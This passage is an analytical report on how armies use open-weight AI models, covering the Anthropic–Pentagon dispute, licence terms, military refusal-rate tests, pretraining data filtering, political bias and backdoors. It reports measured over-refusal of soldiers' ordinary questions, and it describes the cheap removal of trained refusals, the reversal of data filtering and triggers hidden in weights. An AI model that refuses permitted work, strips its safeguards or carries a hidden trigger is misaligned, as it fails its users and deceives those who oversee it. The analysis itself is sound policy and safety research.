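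Part of this criticism seems confused. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, so both have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either would take up about 671 gigabytes, too much for a small drone. V3 needs less computing for each answer because it doesn't write out long chains of reasoning first, and this may be what the researchers meant. Or they may have been testing one of the small distilled models under the wrong name. The mistake might be in the Chinese articles or in the English summary, but it matters either way, because an army that wants to rely on a model needs to know which one it has tested.

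The complaint about dangerous advice is more serious. Evaluators at defence research institutes also found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. A model can pass a small trial and still be unsafe to connect to weapons. If it assigns a target wrongly in 1% of scenarios, a test of 20 scenarios would miss the fault about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Testers would need about 300 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

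Other analysts worry that anyone, including the PLA's enemies, can study a public model for weaknesses. They also fear tampering and data leaks. Supporters of wide use respond by proposing shared verification of the model, watermarks that make material traceable, and stronger login checks. These safeguards might help against tampering and leaks, but they would not stop a model from picking the wrong target when an authorised officer asks it a question.

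Chinese developers train their models to conform to Communist Party ideology, and Haver argues that analysts who rely on them may get less objective intelligence. A foreign model would have its own biases, but it would be less likely to give a Chinese commander answers slanted toward the Party's views.

### Whether a Chinese developer could refuse

Meta is an American company, and the US government did not want the PLA to have its technology, so Meta could at least object to ChatBIT. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu answer to the same state as the PLA. They would also have little to withhold from a military that already has their weights.

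The American companies in the House inquiry show that a model can be used with little involvement from its developer. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support. Both Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, said that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit can use Qwen in the same way, so a tender that names the model is not evidence that Alibaba approved of the project or knew about it. The US State Department, however, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The statement that Reuters printed contains no evidence for this. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered Reuters' questions.

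There is no well-known case of a Chinese AI developer publicly refusing the PLA. The companies may want the business or be afraid to refuse, or the PLA may have downloaded their models without asking. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, but it is unclear from the text alone what would happen to a company that turned down an ordinary military contract. An American developer's position is easier to observe, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went to open court.

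The most specific claim about contact between a developer and the PLA concerns Zhipu. In an annex to their report, the House committees wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence.

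The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Their report's classified annex may contain more, but outsiders cannot check the claim as they can check a published tender. World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language summary of a CNN investigation, repeats the claim without adding a second source. Zhipu has rejected a related American accusation, saying that the Commerce Department's 2025 decision to put it on a list of restricted buyers had no factual basis.

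If the visits took place, their purpose is unclear, since the bureau could have downloaded GLM without them. It may have wanted things that do not come with the weights, such as engineers' help or an early look at the next model. Zhipu's newest model would naturally interest a cyber unit, because the US standards agency NIST had called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. But the visitors could also have come to inspect the company's security, or to ask what its published models would allow foreign hackers to do to China. If they came for help or early access, that would mean the PLA still needed something from Zhipu that the company could in principle refuse to provide.

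China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the American security think tank CNAS (2026). If public release were barred, PLA units could no longer download the newest weights and would have to get them from the developer. The developer would then have the same formal power to refuse as the developer of a closed model, but in practice the government could order it to hand the weights over.

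## Open-weight models in the US and other armed forces

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon spent the next seven months replacing Claude. Downloading an open-weight model is one way around such a refusal. The Pentagon has signed agreements with two American companies that make open-weight models, but the models known to have replaced Claude are closed.

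### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was an early military supplier. In June 2024 it claimed to be the first AI company with frontier models on classified American networks, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Military staff used Claude largely through Maven, a platform for organising intelligence made by the American company Palantir. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes how analysts found satellite images and drone footage in Maven and passed them to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

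The quarrel began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to bring Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

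A sensitive operation abroad had already led Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to worry that Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, describes a memorandum in which Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

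### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation, which she found to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation alone was enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

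The Washington case depended partly on how much control a developer keeps over a model that a customer has already installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed copy of Claude Gov, the version for government customers. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also held that Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under the law even if it restricted Claude with good intentions.

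The same reasoning would apply to a company that publishes its weights, since it also decides what to train into its next model. But the Pentagon could retrain an open-weight model itself, whereas it needed Anthropic to change Claude's behaviour. Anthropic did resolve the refusals the government complained about in court.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered subversive and deceptive acts, not an honest contractor enforcing limits it had openly stated. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

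On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

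The Pentagon argues that a company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. In March it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael said that law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses Anthropic objected to, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, accused Anthropic of demanding what amounted to "an operational veto". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* also reports her concern that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about.

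Anthropic defended its limit on fully autonomous weapons by saying that today's best models are not reliable enough for them and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. In its October petition, it argued that the appeal ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's red lines, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

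Swingle's argument is strongest against a refusal in the middle of an operation, when an officer has no time to find another tool. It is weaker against a limit in a contract, which the Pentagon can read in advance and reject, as it did here. Michael's point about the law also helps him less than it seems to, because if the law already bars both uses, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the military very little. The two sides were really arguing about who decides in doubtful cases, such as when an agency wants to analyse legally obtained data about Americans.

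Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These cover far more military work than the two limits Anthropic has described. Banning them would make the Pentagon's position much easier to defend, but the terms at issue in the appeal ruling concerned only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

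### Seven months to leave Claude

Hegseth gave his department six months from 27 February to move to another provider. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing replacements. On 10 September Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work and would finish by the end of the month. On 5 October, 39 days after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

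Officials and outsiders disagree about how smoothly this went. Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who said that Claude was part of Maven and that the department was still using it for intelligence and for operations against Iran in the week before the October announcement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, said the delay showed that these models are "not just plug and play".

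The Pentagon may not have stopped completely even then. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether it was using Claude, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses. In May, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) had noted reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Michael treated Mythos as a separate matter because of its ability to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

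Seven months is therefore a rough measure of how long a large military takes to replace a closed model when the old one keeps working. The government required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the handover, and staff used it throughout. The switch required engineering, testing and retraining people during a war that gave commanders good reason to put off any change. A sudden withdrawal could have been much more disruptive, at least wherever the Pentagon used Claude through Anthropic's or a partner's servers.

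Engineers would still have had to do some of this work with an open-weight model, because a platform built around one model needs adjusting and retesting when they change to another. But with open weights, a developer's objection need not force them to change models. The PLA laboratory that apparently asked for a Llama-based model had no need to negotiate with Meta or look for a replacement.

### What replaced Claude

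Most of the replacement came from other closed suppliers. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order and accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected. It kept some limits, including supplying its models only through the cloud. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out a potentially important difference in wording. Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, with a person involved before a weapon fires. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of human responsibility for the use of force, which a military could assign to an officer afterwards.

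By September Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, though he had a clear interest in saying so. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million defence staff had used by May, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. But that official blamed missing features, such as a connection to the inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is best.

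The Pentagon also wanted models that refuse less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) includes part of a contract document that called for a version of an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but not of what OpenAI agreed to. The Pentagon would not have needed a developer's agreement to reduce refusals in an open-weight model.

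Building its own model would give the Pentagon even more control, but there is less evidence of progress on this. Bloomberg reported in March that the department was working "to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools. That could mean government-built models, but the step Bloomberg went on to describe was installing a different large language model. A model that the government tunes and runs itself may still depend on a company for the expensive pre-training.

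On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to bring AI from seven companies onto its classified networks, and it added an eighth later that day. Two of the companies supply open-weight models. One is Nvidia, whose agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of models for AI agents, according to TechSpot. The other is Reflection AI, a Nvidia-backed start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" and said the aim was to avoid depending on any one partner.

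The War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, said that under the agreements the companies would provide resources to deploy their products on secret and more highly classified networks. The Pentagon therefore still wanted developers' help with models that anyone can download, and a developer can refuse to give that help even after it has published its weights. The announcement gave no sums or dates, and some of the companies had not yet finished their contracts.

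Reflection had not released any model when it signed. It unveiled its first, Beam, on 5 October, the day the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, and Deutscher reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (2026) that the weights were out by 16 October. Unless Reflection had given the military an early copy, Beam played no part in the migration. The company says that Beam scores about as well on advanced reasoning tests as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu. El Balad's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أمريكي مفتوح الأوزان يقتحم السباق*, a summary of an Axios report, says the Pentagon avoids Chinese models for security reasons, so Beam would be useful to it if Reflection's claim is right.

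Nemotron could have contributed earlier, because Nvidia had already published versions of it. But when Michael described Claude's replacement in September, he named ChatGPT and Grok. Classified projects may use Nemotron. Judging by public information, open-weight models have taken over little of Claude's former work, and their main value to the Pentagon so far has been as a backup.

The Pentagon could do this because its closed suppliers were competing with one another. After Anthropic refused, at least three other American companies still offered strong models on looser terms. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the department would have had to accept those limits, force the companies to drop them, or rely on open-weight models, which it could run without the companies' agreement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a different case for open models, arguing that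 they improve security because users can inspect them. But nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its billions of parameters. Swingle's worry about hidden restrictions would also apply to Nemotron, though the military could test the model for as long as it liked and retrain it if it found any.

### Llama and gpt-oss in American defence work

Meta had already made an exception for military use of its Llama models before the Pentagon's new effort. On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It also extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Llama's acceptable use policy still banned military use by everyone else.

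This permission mattered more to Lockheed Martin than a ban had mattered to the ChatBIT team, because a large American contractor has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and Meta could take it to court. Llama's licence therefore most constrained the users Meta was happiest to serve, and Meta could help them by waiving a rule.

The contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama on the same day. It had fine-tuned this version of Llama 3 on material including military doctrine and the laws of war, for work such as planning operations. Scale's advertising showed the model recommending bombs for an attack on a building, but targeting experts who saw the answer told The Intercept that it was useless. Like the Chinese projects on Llama, Defense Llama is better evidence that a model is easy to fine-tune for military work than that the result is good.

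The American company EdgeRunner AI did something similar with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Its 2025 paper, *EdgeRunner 20B*, describes fine-tuning the model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On four tests covering combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, the fine-tuned model mostly matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model. The company wrote the tests and sells the product, so an independent evaluation could be less favourable. The paper does not show that troops rely on the model.

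EdgeRunner's model is small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has a cloud-only rule, meant partly to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but the rule does not cover gpt-oss. OpenAI published gpt-oss under a standard open-source licence, so an engineer who wants to run an OpenAI model on a drone can download it.

### France and Singapore

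Some smaller powers have turned to Mistral, the Paris company behind Mistral-7B, which publishes the weights of only some of its models. In January 2026 France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its armed forces access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. In 2025 Singapore's defence research agencies agreed to work with the company on models to help its armed forces make decisions and plan missions.

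Both governments are working with the developer, Mistral, so neither is getting around a refusal. They want control over where their data goes, and they may also want to depend less on American companies. Mistral could still refuse to give either of them its next closed model.

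## Limits a developer can attach to a model or build into it

Meta's ban on military use of Llama was a term of the licence, so Meta could open the model to American defence agencies by announcing it, without having to change the model. A developer can also build limits into the weights, by training a model to refuse certain requests or by leaving some subjects out of its training. These limits come with every copy, but anyone with a copy can try to undo them.

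### What the licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", in a list of activities that could kill or injure people. Users also agree not to let anyone else use the model for these purposes. Meta kept the clause for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The Llama 4 terms, reproduced in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, add a ban on removing safety measures or restoring functions that Meta has disabled. A ministry that retrained Llama 4 to stop refusing its requests would therefore break the terms even if Meta did not object to the requests themselves.

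The policy is much less clear about surveillance. It forbids collecting or inferring sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". This restricts a company that collects health records, but an interior ministry often works under laws that let it monitor people, and its government can pass more. The policy also bans harassing individuals or groups, which gives Meta firmer grounds to object to a tool for finding dissidents, though the ministry would presumably reply that it was enforcing the law.

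Other developers attach almost no conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices. The licence doesn't prohibit any particular uses, so DeepSeek could not use it to object to an army running R1.

Some newer Chinese licences are stricter, but mainly about commercial use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This could give a developer leverage over a company with millions of paying customers, but it would rarely affect an army, which is not a commercial user.

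### Why a foreign army can ignore them

The ChatBIT team revealed its breach of Meta's terms by naming Llama in its paper. A more careful team could have left the name out, and the model's answers might not have revealed the use of Llama. A company that runs its own model can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text or images as the model's work. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run downloaded weights can skip this step and can remove marks the developer has built into the weights.

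Even if Meta had proof, courts outside China would generally refuse to hear a claim over the PLA's actions because of state immunity. Meta could sue in China, but the judges would have to order the PLA to abandon a military project for the benefit of an American company. Defence companies do not always have this immunity. An American court might award damages against NORINCO, for example, but Meta would have trouble collecting them because American sanctions already keep NORINCO out of the US market.

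Even if a developer won in court, the user would still have the weights. They are a file of numbers, which cannot expire or check for permission by itself. The software that runs them usually comes from someone else and works without contacting the developer. If the developer supplied software that checked for permission, the user could run the weights with a different program. The developer could encrypt the file and release the key only to approved users, but then the model would no longer be open-weight.

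Takedowns have the same weakness, since deleting a model from Hugging Face does not affect a unit that has already moved the weights to an isolated network. There can also be a great many copies. CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. People also alter models, rename them and build them into other products, so some users do not know whose model they have.

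If a developer releases a corrected version of a flawed model, only users who choose to install it get the correction. A military that likes what the old version does can keep using it.

### How often models refuse soldiers

Developers often train a model to decline requests that their policies forbid. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares Llama 2's policy with its training. Meta said it had used people's ratings of answers to train the model away from crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. These categories closely match the policy's prohibitions, but they don't include ordinary military work, which the policy also bans. Meta may have banned military use without specifically training the model to refuse it.

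Models nevertheless refuse many military questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which made the military models and has a commercial reason to show that ordinary models refuse too much. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe.

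A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model decided whether the answer was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the model did not know. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a closed model, refused most often, at 98.2%. The open-weight models varied widely, as these results for the veterans' questions show:

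| Open-weight model | Developer | Refused | Deflected | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 25.8% | 6.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 42.7% | 3.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 48.9% | 2.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | 64.6% | 6.8% | 28.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 69.7% | 21.3% | 8.7% |
| Kimi K2 Think | Moonshot AI | 73.5% | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 96.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

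The remaining answers were blank or said that the model lacked the information. Some of the blanks probably came from the hosting service's filters. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 30B, for example, returned nothing for 4.2% of the questions when the researchers used it through Amazon. A military that ran the weights itself would not have Amazon's filters.

The veterans deliberately picked questions that were likely to trigger refusals, so the 97% rate for gpt-oss can't be applied to a soldier's daily requests. Refusal rates also depend heavily on wording. The researchers had three other models write variations on the veterans' questions, and Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, refused 30.1% of these, compared with 80.8% of the originals. The method may also miss some evasions, because a response that avoids the question counts as an answer unless it uses one of the listed phrases. American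 veterans wrote the questions, so a Chinese officer asking in Chinese might get different results.

Still, the gap between DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss is too large for these problems to explain easily. Each developer decides which refusals to train into its model, and a military that finds one model refuses too often can download another. If DeepSeek's model also refuses this rarely in Chinese, a PLA unit would have had one more reason to prefer it.

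Refusals can survive a good deal of adaptation. EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, but teaching the model about military work barely did so here.

Anyone who holds the weights can still remove refusals, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates would take a few thousand dollars of computing for Zhipu's newest model. Trained refusals are therefore a more serious obstacle to an office that uses the model unmodified than to an army with engineers, who can remove them with little trouble.

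### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are fragile because the information a model is trained not to give remains in its weights. Pre-training puts it there, and later safety training mostly changes when the model uses it. A developer could instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training to keep that information out of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered the data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Another version added a second step near the end of training, in which a small model read the suspicious documents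 and kept the harmless ones. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The researchers tested the models on questions about subjects, such as virology, that are related to biological weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Their protection also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as protection added after pre-training could withstand.

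Later work suggests that filtering might be even more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of each page. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equal to dividing the computing power by about 30. With both methods, the effect grew as the models got larger.

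Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made their model worse at medicine while it was learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the weights once to make medical text harder for the model to predict. They then measured how much medical text an opponent would need to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens, roughly 20 times as much as with filtering alone.

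But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was pre-trained on. Undoing these protections costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data.

Getting that data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the makers of the biology material they used spent more than $200,000 on it and the related datasets and tests, and that material was fairly harmless. Experts would have to write or collect anything more dangerous. That is a real barrier for a small group of amateurs, but a state with a weapons programme probably employs such experts already. Filtering is therefore least effective against states like these, which can also ignore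 a licence.

In some fields, the data needed to restore a removed capability is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but further training on those proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost at most about $80. The sequences came from a public database, so nobody would have to pay experts to write them.

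A user can also put the missing knowledge into the question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions with summaries of scientific papers that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. They add that a model helps less here, because a person who can find the right paper can read it. They also tried teaching a filtered model false biology, but this added little protection and sometimes made the model better at the test.

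### Why filtering suits weapons better than surveillance

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that a model gets from a small share of its training documents. For example, a model that has never read about a particular laboratory technique is unlikely to work it out. Filtering has been much less successful against general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

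Even to keep out technical knowledge, a developer has to remove a lot of training data. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic within a field does not. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. So to keep out a narrow body of weapons knowledge, a developer may need to remove much of the harmless science around it, which would make the model less useful to biologists. Computer security knowledge is even harder to filter, because people who defend a network need to know how others would attack it.

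The surveillance the interior ministry wants requires little specialised knowledge. To flag posts that criticise the government, a model has to recognise complaints, sarcasm and the names of politicians. It learns to do this from ordinary text such as news reports, novels and product reviews, so there is no separate set of surveillance documents that a developer could remove from the training data. A model that could not tell criticism from praise would also be useless to a shop sorting customer complaints.

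The developer could leave facts about particular dissidents or banned organisations out of the training data, but the ministry could put a list of names in its instructions. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use technical information supplied in the prompt, and a list of names is much simpler. Much of what the PLA has asked for in its tenders, such as translating reports and drafting documents, is also simpler. Filtering could make a model worse at designing a pathogen, but nobody has a comparable way to make it worse at office work for an intelligence service.

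### A Ugandan chatbot with Beijing's views

Some behaviors a developer trains into a model persist even if the developer does nothing to protect them, because the people who adapt the model do not notice or do not care. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a chatbot for speakers of local languages in Uganda, built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China. It also softened criticism of Uganda's government.

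The second finding is harder to explain, since Alibaba had no obvious reason to train Qwen to protect Ugandan politicians. Qwen may have learned a general habit of treating governments gently, or the caution may come from the Ugandan developers' own data. Testers could check by asking the original Qwen-3 the same questions.

Chinese developers have a legal reason to train models this way. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services in China to follow "core socialist values" and to avoid content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A developer could meet part of this requirement with filters around the model, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found censorship in DeepSeek R1 itself. The censorship appeared in more than one language and passed to models distilled from R1. The Llama-based "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory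 asked for might therefore reflect some of Beijing's political views through R1.

Refusals are only a small part of this influence. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek gave an error or an empty reply on 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics. More often it answered but left things out or changed the emphasis, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or calls for collective action. A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may not realise that an answer is slanted.

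A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a test in which people read four models' answers to 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen gave answers with propaganda framing to 30 of the questions (94%) and DeepSeek to 25 (78%). Some models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. A foreign buyer that tests a model only in English could miss much of its political training.

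Wang reports that some companies offering DeepSeek's model outside China tried to remove its pro-Beijing bias, not always successfully, and that others did not try. A company running a shopping assistant, for example, has little reason to spend money changing how its model describes Tiananmen Square.

Political training may affect technical work too. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned a subject the Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. The rest of the request could be an ordinary programming task. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the party line. Deliberate sabotage seems less likely, since few of China's rivals mention Tibet when they ask for code.

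### Hidden triggers and open threats

A developer could, however, plant a flaw deliberately. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then does something its user does not want. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several groups that modify and redistribute them, any of which could add a backdoor. They describe this as a risk and do not report a case of a developer using a backdoor against a foreign military.

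Users would struggle to rule out a backdoor. They can test a model on thousands of inputs without finding the trigger, and reading the weights would not reveal it. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. An army could reduce the danger by retraining the model and keeping it away from weapons and other important systems, but it could not be certain the backdoor was gone.

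A developer would struggle to use a secret backdoor as leverage. To get an army to drop a project, the developer would have to tell it that the model could be made to fail. The army could then stop using that model, search for the trigger or switch to another developer's weights. Every other customer would also hear about the threat, and hospitals and banks would have good reason to leave. A backdoor is more useful for a single act of sabotage, especially if a government orders it, than for enforcing terms of use over several years.

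Political bias in a model gives its developer even less leverage. Alibaba may influence what Ugandans read about China, but it cannot use that influence to stop Uganda's government from adapting Qwen for its police. Developers can announce what a model is trained to refuse, and customers can check, but a customer that knows about a refusal can also remove it.

A developer can lose customers merely because they suspect it of hiding something in its models. The Pentagon avoids Chinese models for security reasons, and some Chinese officers worry about tampering even in DeepSeek's. A developer that wants foreign governments to rely on its models and adopt later ones therefore has a strong reason to keep hidden behaviour out of them.

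## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A government that downloads a model can use only the ones developers have published, and the best closed models are usually better. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most recent estimates fall between two and eight months. The power this lag gives the developer of a closed model depends on what the government wants to do.

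### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to pick a score and count the days between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

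After an open-weight model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag was almost twice as long for a buyer that avoids Chinese models, as the Pentagon does.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to late May 2026. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, so these figures include the waiting time between releases.

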